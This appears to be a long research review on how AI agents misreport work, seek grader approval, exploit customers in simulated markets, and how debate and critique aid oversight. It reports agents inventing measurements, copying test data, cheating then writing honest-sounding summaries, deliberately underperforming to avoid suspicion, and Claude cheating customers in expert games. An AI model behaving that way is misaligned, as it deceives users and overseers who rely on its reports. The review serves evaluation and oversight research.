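| Add a check that blocks code with type errors, to a project that already has 258 of them | Left the errors in place, usually by checking only newly changed files | 69 of 100 |
| Describe the finished work on the chart, after unreliable timings | Invented a measurement | 38 of 100 |
| Answer a review program that asks whether the speed has been verified | Invented measurements | 109 of 691 |
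| Supply a screenshot of a new design, with no working browser | Supplied a mock-up without saying so | 22 of 175 |

The two rows of invented measurements come from replaying the end of a run that had already gone badly, so they are weak evidence of how often such runs occur. In an ordinary set of 77 runs on the chart, the model only twice knowingly spoiled the appearance to meet the target and then marked the work as ready.

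The model's written reasoning gave little warning of false reports. The reasoning just before one often contained only a plan to summarise the work, so a developer who monitors agents by reading their reasoning could miss the problem.

These tests do not confirm Greenblatt's account of Claude. In a comparison of 20 models, Opus 4.5 was among those least likely to cheat and least likely to invent an answer about a nonexistent command. But the tests mostly count blatant cheating, while Greenblatt complained of subtler omissions, which are harder to score.

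A smaller test began when a developer building a spam filter asked a coding assistant for about ten new example messages to improve it. The assistant copied messages from the test set, so the filter's score rose without the filter getting better. The developer then gave four models the same request 20 times each. Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 runs and never disclosed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied them in 11 and disclosed it in 2. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a message outright, but with only 20 runs each, their true rates of copying could still be as high as about 14%.

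### Work that depends on the checker

Some of this behaviour depends on who the model is told will evaluate its work. In the task with 258 errors, the researchers added a sentence telling DeepSeek who would review its check. It took fewer shortcuts when told the reviewer was a senior engineer than when told it was a simple program that searches the text for patterns. In the second case, it often guessed which phrase the program would look for and included it in the check.

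Asking an AI agent to summarize its work can make it cheat more often. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number by guessing, but could cheat by reading it from a file. It cheated in 41 of 98 runs. When the researchers also asked for a graded summary of its method, it cheated in 50 of 89 runs, and 46 of those 50 summaries described an honest search. Telling the model that a grader would review all its commands reduced the cheating considerably.

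Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more attentive to its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The experiment worked like this:

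1. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
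|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers did not simply state the grader's preferences in the instructions because a capable model might recognise a test and behave accordingly.

The late version broke the promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% is less informative than the fall to 9%. The fall suggests that the late version's honesty depended on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over users and developers also tended to grow during training, while preferences between other parties changed little.

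This is good evidence that more training on a grader's approval made this model give more weight to what the grader would approve. OpenAI did not release these versions, so the result does not measure how ChatGPT reports its work. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Differences in training could explain this, but nobody has tested which one matters.

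### How a habit spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Related work borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If nothing else changes the trait, the equation reduces to:

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

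A modest bias in the grader can lead a model to gloss over problems in nearly all its reports. Suppose 20% of a model's reports gloss over problems, and the grader accepts 60% of those and 40% of candid ones. The average reward is then 0.44. The covariance between glossing over problems and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.032, and dividing it by 0.44 gives a rise of 7 percentage points, to 27%, after one round of training. If every round works the same way, the share reaches 65% after five rounds and 94% after ten.

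A trait can spread even if the grader does not score it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked patterns of activity inside a model as it trained on school mathematics, with rewards only for correct answers. Patterns that happened to accompany correct answers at the start generally strengthened, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally weakened. Most of the change came in the first three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving.

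An AI agent that finishes a job has good reason to report it confidently, so rewarding finished jobs also tends to reward confident reports. The model may then sound just as confident about jobs it has not finished. If so, a developer who grades only the work, even with perfect accuracy, could end up with unreliable reports.

Training on many different tasks may favour the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards, because this helps on every task, while adding check marks helps only where the grader rewards them. *Physics of RL* gives a mathematical model of this idea in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It is a toy model, so it gives a reason to look for the effect in real systems but does not show how large the effect is.

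### Asking the agent

Asking an agent how it generally behaves is the easiest check, but the answer is nearly worthless. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including variants of the same model, to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a company's policy. They then compared the predictions with the models' actual behaviour in nine sets of tests, using a correlation where 0 means the prediction was useless and 1 means it was perfect.

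| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
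| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers seem to contain some information about AI assistants in general but very little about the model answering. The models also estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Leading models described themselves no more accurately than small ones. A buyer would learn more about how an agent is likely to behave from published tests of its competitors than from asking the agent itself.

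Asking an agent about a finished job can work much better. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said right away that it had not. But when the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B whether the task with 258 errors was fully complete and correct, it noted in its private reasoning 92% of the time that the task was not, but told the user so only 33% of the time.

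An agent's admission of fault can be as unreliable as its claim of success. In the spam-filter test, the developer always complained afterward that some of the new examples were identical to test messages. GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 had not copied any, but neither objected. Sonnet 5 often agreed, with some reason, because its examples were close in form to the test messages. If an agent accepts complaints whether or not they are true, a customer can't use its agreement to tell whether a complaint is right.

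Customers are safer asking for something they can check, such as the output of a particular test. Even then, the output should come from a record the agent cannot edit. When researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that a grader would review its log of guesses, the model invented entries in 26 of the 45 runs in which it cheated.

### Mistaken or misleading

An agent that wrongly reports success may believe it has succeeded. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about programming tasks, even when the model stood to lose from being wrong.

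In one of their experiments, a model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for each job it completed correctly and lost $1 for each failure, and it could turn down any offer. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. A model that puts its chance of success at 80% expects to make 60 cents a job, but if it accepts every job, it will break even on average. GPT-4.1 hardly adjusted as it saw its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the jobs and made money, though it too remained overconfident.

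Nobody in this experiment needed persuading, and the overconfident models hurt only their own results. Their decisions were consistent with the chances they reported, which suggests they were acting on those estimates. This looks like honest miscalibration, meaning the stated chances are wrong, but not because of their effect on a listener.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for their chance of success after every step of 499 longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and slowly on those they failed, so by the end they were confident about both. An agent like this could report success on a failed job in good faith. (The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest agents may be better calibrated.)

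One way to separate a mistake from persuasion is to change who will check the work. A mistaken agent has no reason to behave differently, but an agent that is counting on a weak check does. Researchers tried this with two of DeepSeek's runs on the chart, restarting each one many times from a point shortly before it marked the work as ready:

- In the first, the model had met the target by spoiling the chart's appearance. When it learned that the automatic test was back on, it stopped marking such work as ready.
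- In the second, the timings were unreliable and the model had talked itself into believing that the chart was fast enough. It marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 restarts with the test off and 55 of 57 with it on.

The second run looks more like self-deception than an attempt to fool anyone. But the model also invented measurements for its report in that run, so an agent can be mistaken about its work and misleading about the evidence at the same time. The two failures look the same to the customer, but the developer needs to distinguish them because better calibration would fix only the mistakes.

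### What complaints can correct

Customers dislike paying for unfinished work, so a company that sells agents has good reason to fix the problem. But, as with ChatGPT's flattery, customers complain only about what they notice. If an agent fails at 20 jobs out of 100, 10 visibly and 10 not, customers might complain about 90% of the visible failures and 5% of the hidden ones.

| What the company does | Visible failures | Hidden failures | Complaints |
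|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Fixes half of the visible failures | 5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Fixes half of the hidden failures | 10 | 5 | 9.25 |
| Makes half of the visible failures look like successes | 5 | 15 | 5.25 |

Fixing visible failures removes 18 times as many complaints as fixing the same number of hidden ones. Making failures look like successes removes almost as many, even though the agent still fails at 20 jobs. A company that trains its agent to reduce complaints could unintentionally teach it to disguise failures, since the number of complaints is nearly the same either way.

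The argument is weaker where hidden failures come to light later. A customer who finds in June that the work from March was never finished may cancel the contract. AI companies also use their own agents heavily for research. They employ people who can recognise bad work, and they lose time when it goes unnoticed. Greenblatt expects these pressures to help, perhaps a good deal, but thinks companies could solve the problem only for the most commercially important tasks that are also fairly easy to verify. Research on AI safety, which is often harder to judge, might then benefit little.

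The laboratories describe their models more favourably than Greenblatt does. Anthropic's system card (its published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, a successor to Opus 4.6, called it the "best-aligned model that we have released to date". Greenblatt, judging only from Anthropic's documents, guessed that the improvement was real but modest. When given impossible tasks and clearly told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models. Greenblatt also argued that tests with a fixed set of tasks make new models look better behaved than they are, because models misbehave most at the limit of their abilities, and that limit keeps rising.

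The system cards are partly advertising, but they also disclose bad behavior. As Højmark and colleagues point out, Anthropic disclosed that a Mythos model had obtained the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Anthropic also reported that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their work to it.

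Developers can also train for honesty directly. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its model's scores on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

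In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts cover tasks like Greenblatt's own, adjusted for what newer agents can do. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

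## Laboratory markets with AI sellers and AI products

It is often impossible to tell whether a real buyer got what they needed. Experimenters can tell in a market they invent, because they decide what each buyer needs and record what each seller provides. The economist Alexander Erlei has run three such studies, two of them with co-authors. In two of the studies, AI models sell a service, and in the third, people choose among AI products whose quality they cannot see.

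### A game with two treatments

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) uses a game that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter ran with 936 people in 2011. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only an expert can tell which.

1. Each expert posts two prices between 1 and 11, one for a cheap treatment and one, at least as high, for an expensive treatment.
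2. Each customer sees all the prices, then picks an expert or stays out. Staying out pays 1.6.
3. The expert learns how big the problem is, chooses a treatment and charges one of the two prices. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems. The expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds.
4. The customer receives 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays either way.

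An expert, such as a car mechanic, can undertreat a big problem, overtreat a small one, or overcharge by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

Without safeguards, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, *p*. The treatment works half the time, so the customer can expect:

0.5 × (10 − *p*) + 0.5 × (0 − *p*) = 5 − *p*

This beats the 1.6 for staying out only if *p* is below 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, so customers should enter only at a price of 3 or less. Competition should push the price down to 3, where each customer expects to earn 2 and an expert earns 1 per customer. The eight players would then earn 12 in total, half of the 24 they could earn if every customer got the right treatment.

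In theory, either of two safeguards closes this gap:

- Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert must charge the price for that treatment. Prices of 3 and 7 leave a profit of 1 on either treatment, which removes the reason to cheat. Customers then pay 5 on average and can expect to gain 5.
- Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but may still overcharge. Customers therefore look only at the higher price, which competition should push down to 5. They again expect to gain 5.

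For an AI service, verifiability could mean proof of which model answered a question, and liability could mean that the provider pays for wrong answers. In the 2011 experiment, liability greatly improved the results. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, and letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference.

### People and Claude as experts

Erlei ran single rounds of the game with people in both roles, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles, and with Claude selling to people. When Claude sold to people, it had instructions to maximise the payoff of the person it represented, and the customers knew they were dealing with an AI. One version of Claude had only the rules of the game. A second also had 300 results from earlier rounds between copies of Claude, and a third had the rules and 300 results from rounds between people. The table shows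 the players' total income as a share of the most they could have earned.

| Safeguard | People sell to people | Claude sells to people | Claude sells to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37–38% | 27% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39–43% | 27% |
| Liability | 84% | 83–84% | 100% |

Every customer stayed out of the market, which left the players with the 27% in the last column. Claude's customers always expected to be cheated, and its prices were too high for anyone who expected that. With liability, all of the customers entered the market.

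Without safeguards, the human market did better than the 50% that theory predicts, because most human experts were honest. Only 15–20% chose to overcharge, and about 30% intended to cheat at least one of their four customers. About two-thirds of customers took the risk of entering. With either safeguard, the human market fell short of the predicted 100%, partly because about a third of customers stayed out under verifiability and a fifth under liability. The participants may have understood the game better than ordinary shoppers would, since around 60% of those who started the survey did not get past the comprehension questions.

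When Claude acted as the expert for human customers, it always gave the cheap treatment unless liability prevented it. Without safeguards, only 44–50% of customers approached it, and the others had good reason to stay away. The version given only the rules posted prices of 3 and 5 and charged everyone 5, so customers could expect to gain nothing. With liability, about 77% approached Claude, nearly the same share as approached human experts.

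Under verifiability, after seeing how people had traded, Claude copied the prices of honest sellers, 4 and 8, which gave it a profit of 2 on either treatment. Equal profits suggest to customers that an expert has no reason to cheat, and 67% of them came, as many as came to human experts. An honest expert would have left them with an average gain of 4. Claude gave them all the cheap treatment, which left them with 1, although cheating earned it nothing extra. The data Claude saw included which prices customers had chosen, but nobody had changed the model's parameters to attract customers, so this is not training on approval.

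Sellers nearly always earned more by using Claude. Without safeguards, a group of four experts earned between 1.2 and 6.0 more than in the human market, while their four customers earned between 4.5 and 8.9 less.

Liability did not fully protect customers either, since a liable seller has to provide a solution but may still charge too much for it. Two versions of Claude set the higher price at 8 and always charged it, which left each group of customers 3.3 worse off than with human experts. The third version, which had seen only trades between copies of Claude, set the higher price at 6, and its customers were 2.9 better off.

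### Showing customers the AI's objective

Erlei then let about 300 human experts decide whether to hand their pricing and treatment choices to Claude, and a large majority did. In one set of rounds, Claude always had instructions to maximise the expert's own payoff. In another, experts could choose Claude's objective. They most often chose to maximise either their own payoff or the total payoff of expert and customer. About 20% chose fairness between expert and customer.

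Some customers could see the objective and others could not. These are the results without safeguards:

| Claude's objective | Shown to customers? | Share of maximum income | Average customer earned | Average expert earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

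Disclosure helped most when experts could choose their AI's objective, because customers could then avoid experts with selfish AIs. The share of customers who picked such an expert fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked an expert whose AI maximised total payoff rose from 20% to 58%.

The last row shows why sellers might not disclose voluntarily. Experts earned the most when their AI was selfish and customers didn't know it. Those customers earned 1.2 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out. But under verifiability, experts earned the most when they chose their AI's objective and customers could see it. Under liability, disclosure did not significantly change efficiency.

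The experiment probably overstates what disclosure would achieve in a real market. The experts did not know that customers might see the objective, so they had no reason to choose one that would look good. The experimenter also guaranteed that the displayed objective was the real one. Without that guarantee, every seller would claim to care about the customer, and Erlei acknowledges that customers would learn nothing from the claim.

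An objective can mislead even when it is stated truthfully. "Maximise total payoff" sounds generous, but it doesn't discourage overcharging, which moves money from customer to expert and leaves the total unchanged. When copies of Claude traded with each other under liability, experts with this objective overcharged 92% of the time. Those told to care about fairness charged the honest price 98% of the time.

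### AI agents trading with each other

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), Erlei and Lukas Meub tested whether an AI agent shopping for a customer would recognise a selfish seller. Copies of GPT-5.1 played both the customers and the sellers, called experts. In single rounds without safeguards, almost no customers entered the market unless the experts had instructions to maximise total payoff. Those experts attracted nearly every customer but charged too little to make a profit.

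The customers responded to prices but did not infer the expert's incentives from them. Under verifiability, experts with no stated objective charged 4 and 7 on average, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every customer entered. Selfish experts charged 5 and 9, which made the two treatments equally profitable, and no customer entered. Both kinds of expert intended to cheat, so the customers were right to avoid the selfish ones, but they apparently did so only because the prices were high.

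Erlei and Meub also had the same eight agents play 16 rounds. Prices fell during the first few rounds, and from the fourth round nearly all customers of selfish experts were buying. These experts still planned to undertreat almost every big problem. At the average price of about 4, customers could expect to gain about 1, again less than they would get by staying out. Customers who could identify the expert that had cheated them did not punish it enough to change its behaviour. In the 2011 experiment, the equivalent human sellers undertreated 73% of customers with big problems when the sellers were anonymous, and 64% when customers could recognise them.

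The paper also reports that verifiability and reputation often reduced the agents' total income. This finding is doubtful because luck seems to have played a large part. If every expert gives the cheap treatment, the income from a trade depends only on whether the customer's problem happens to be small. For anonymous experts with no stated objective, the published averages imply that about 37% of customers had big problems without verifiability and about 60% with it, although the game sets the chance at 50%. That difference alone could explain the fall in income. The evidence that the experts cheated does not depend on how many customers happened to have big problems.

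### Ten AI systems, some of them lemons

In the third study, the AI is the product. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin lesion looked malignant, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The set of systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

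Each system had a score for accuracy on a test and a rating for the quality of its training data, which represented how well the system would work outside the test. Good systems did well on both. All lemons had poor data, but a third still had high accuracy scores, like products that do well on a benchmark and fail in use.

The researchers varied two things:

- Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.
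- People saw either no information about the systems or their accuracy scores.

This three-by-two design produced six groups of 50 people. A seventh group of 30 people served as a benchmark and saw both accuracy and data quality in a market with nine lemons.

With six lemons, for example, six systems have high accuracy scores: the four good ones and two of the lemons. Picking one of these at random gives a two-thirds chance of a good system and a 65% chance of a right answer. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

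| Lemons among the ten systems | Right answers when choosing blindly | Right answers when choosing by accuracy score | Right answers when seeing both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | – |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | – |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Erlei and colleagues expected, based on earlier research, that people would get about 55% right on their own. Someone at that level should always delegate when there are three lemons. With six, they should delegate only if they can see the accuracy scores, and with nine only if they can see both scores.

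People's actual choices varied much less. Across the groups that saw either accuracy scores or no information, they delegated 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine, so they used AI too little when most of it was good and too much when most of it was bad. Nobody had told them how many lemons there were, and their estimates hardly improved even though they learned after each decision whether the answer was right. They guessed too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine.

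The lemons should have been easy to notice, because they were right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions. That is much worse than guessing at random, and anyone who knew which systems were lemons could have been right 85% of the time by reversing their answers. A bad product on sale today is more likely to be only slightly worse than its competitors, which is harder for buyers to learn from experience.

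### What accuracy scores added

Showing accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. They got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten with three lemons, and 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons the gain was about 0.3, which could be due to chance.

Estimates by Erlei and colleagues suggest that this benefit offset about two-thirds of the loss when the number of lemons doubled from three to six, although they describe it as large enough to offset the doubling entirely. Two-thirds is still a substantial benefit from one incomplete piece of information, and it supports requiring sellers to publish a few useful facts even if full disclosure is impractical.

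Full disclosure had a much larger effect, adding about three right answers in every ten decisions compared with no information. But people who could identify the one good system with certainty still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it. On average, they earned 147 coins less than the roughly 810 they would have earned by delegating every decision.

The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but they did not test these explanations. The exact share is also uncertain because the group had only 30 people. Still, the result suggests that some customers will turn down a good product even when they have all the facts. Honest sellers may therefore need to use persuasion too, which makes a sales effort a less reliable sign of a bad product.

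### Differences from a real purchase

A seller has more reason to cheat in a single-round market than a company that sells AI software usually does, because the company wants customers to renew. But the prospect of renewals deters cheating only if customers can tell that they received a bad product. The 16-round markets suggest that some AI agents would keep buying from a dishonest seller even after repeated losses. However, GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer agents may be better shoppers.

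The sellers' objectives were also artificial. Claude cheated reliably when told to maximise the expert's payoff, and often when given no objective, but newer models may behave differently. In the customer-service tests with hidden sales goals, for instance, some models exploited customers' distress, while GPT-6.1-sol rarely promoted the seller's option. A model's behaviour also depends on its training, so a rule that sellers must disclose objectives would need to cover training as well as instructions. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have published all of ChatGPT's standing instructions without revealing that it had trained the model on users' ratings.

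Liability worked so well partly because the game enforced it perfectly and at no cost. An expert who diagnosed a big problem could not choose the cheap treatment. With real liability, as with a warranty, the buyer has to notice the failure and prove it. The small firm with the tax chatbot might learn of a wrong deduction only if the tax authority audited it, perhaps years later. The experts in the game also diagnosed every problem correctly, whereas a real AI system can give bad advice by mistake. Liability gives its developer a reason to fix such mistakes only if the developer expects to pay for them.

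### Labels that sellers can game

In the third study, the share of lemons with high accuracy scores was fixed at one third, and sellers could not raise it. Real sellers can improve their scores by choosing a favourable test, entering many versions of a model and publishing the best result, or training for the benchmark. They can also choose what to measure, as Epic did when it defined sepsis by billing codes.

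The effect of gaming follows from the formula that Erlei and colleagues use for updating a customer's beliefs. If *β* is the share of lemons with a high score, and all good systems have one, then:

chance that a high-scoring system is good = share of good systems / (share of good systems + *β* × share of lemons)

With six lemons among ten systems, this gives:

| Share of lemons with a high score (*β*) | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Chance that its answer is right |
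|---|---|---|
| One-third, as in the experiment | 67% | 65% |
| Two-thirds | 50% | 53% |
| All | 40% | 45% |

Someone who gets 55% right without help should stop relying on the score once more than about 58% of lemons have a high score. Customers may not notice when this happens. If they learned to trust the score while it was informative, they will keep choosing high-scoring systems and do worse than if they had decided for themselves.

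One remedy is to make false claims expensive. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-4o trade goods whose quality only the seller knew. When ratings from earlier buyers were the only safeguard, sellers misrepresented quality. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer who successfully challenged the claim received the deposit minus a fixed fee.

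The seller's profit on each item is the price for the advertised quality, minus the cost of the actual quality, minus the deposit if a challenge succeeds. Suppose a high-quality item sells for 10 and costs 6 to make, a low-quality one costs 2 to make, and the deposit is 5. A seller who honestly sells a high-quality item earns 4. A seller who advertises a low-quality item as high-quality earns 8 if no one challenges the claim and 3 if someone does. With these invented numbers, honest sellers earn more on average only if buyers challenge more than 80% of false claims.

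In the simulation, buyers always learned the true quality after the purchase, so they could challenge any false claim that came with a deposit. The firm with the tax chatbot could not do this for most of the answers it receives. If it detected only one false claim in ten, the deposit in this example would have to exceed 40, four times the price of the product, to make honesty more profitable.

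## Aids for judges who know less than the AI

The firm with the tax chatbot could try to judge the answers better, perhaps with help from a second AI, instead of relying on deposits or liability. The second AI's usefulness depends mostly on whether it has a reason to look for mistakes and whether anyone can check its claims.

### People judging alone

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn which AI to trust. In the third, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then took advice from an AI on five of those questions. The AI argued for the right answer on all of the first four, or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it argued against a right answer that the student had given with, on average,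 95% confidence. The table shows how many of the students who talked with the AI gave up that right answer.

| AI's advice on the first four questions | Students learned the right answer each time | Students got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the students did not learn to distrust the bad adviser (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Feedback taught them to, but it also made a good adviser's one false answer more convincing. A tax chatbot could similarly earn trust on questions users can check and then mislead them on the ones they can't.

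The AI's arguments were more persuasive than its answer alone. When other students saw only a line stating which answer the AI thought correct, 17% gave up their own, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with it. Across all four experiments, knowledge gave some protection. The AI was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the truth among people who were 90% sure of their first answer, but it had almost no such advantage among people who were 50% sure.

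AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's opinions on British policy. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

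The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were poor at telling which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

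Policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment does not show that people ended up with worse views. Most of the effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. However, a buyer could sign a three-year contract in the same week, before the effect fades.

### Explanations that defend the answer

Many products give an explanation or a source with each answer to help users check the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last saw an explanation by a second AI.

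| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them, assuming exactly 70% of the answers were right. They show why overall accuracy hardly changed and why it is a poor measure here. People with an AI explanation accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for accepting more than half of the wrong ones. If 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanations would have raised overall accuracy from 90% to 95%, even though people would still have accepted 60% of the wrong answers.

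The damage was greatest on complex answers, such as lists and summaries, where people given explanations were significantly less accurate than people given the full article. Irons and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so it needs repeating.

The result applies more to biased AI explanations than to AI explanations in general. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they instructed that AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate", and it only sometimes objected. People therefore thought the AI was checking the answers when it had been asked to defend them. A vendor that adds a "verified by AI" panel to its product could easily create the same confusion.

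### Two models arguing opposite answers

Debate gives the advocate an opponent. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested it on questions about science-fiction stories:

1. Two copies of a model read a story of about 7,000 tokens. The judge sees only a question and two possible answers.
2. Each copy argues for a different answer in up to 150 words. It can quote the story, and a tool marks the quotations that really appear there.
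3. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, for three rounds in all.
4. The judge picks an answer.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the whole story got about 89% right on similar questions, so hearing the debate was almost as good as reading the story. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that a preference model rated most likely to persuade a judge. This made AI judges less accurate when they had a single adviser but more accurate in debates, because the debater with the right answer gained more from it. So choosing arguments for their appeal to a judge can help the judge if someone is arguing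 the other side.

The verified quotations probably accounted for much of the benefit, since they gave judges evidence they otherwise lacked. Newer experiments without such quotations have had weaker results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 over claims about little-known technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but fell from 51% to 49% after they questioned a single adviser.

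Debate clearly made people more accurate, but they had started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people ended up right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not help.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A company that uses a cheap model to judge debates between expensive ones could therefore make its oversight worse.

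Debaters can also win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening claims. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might work less well.

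They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories, rather than speaking order, may explain this gap. There were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version, so the two in which the true side spoke first may have been easier.

People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. They may have been better at detective stories, but it would be easy to test whether telling judges to look for such evidence helps.

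### A second model that looks for flaws

A full debate may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes experiments in which one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. Letting the first two models argue further made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost.

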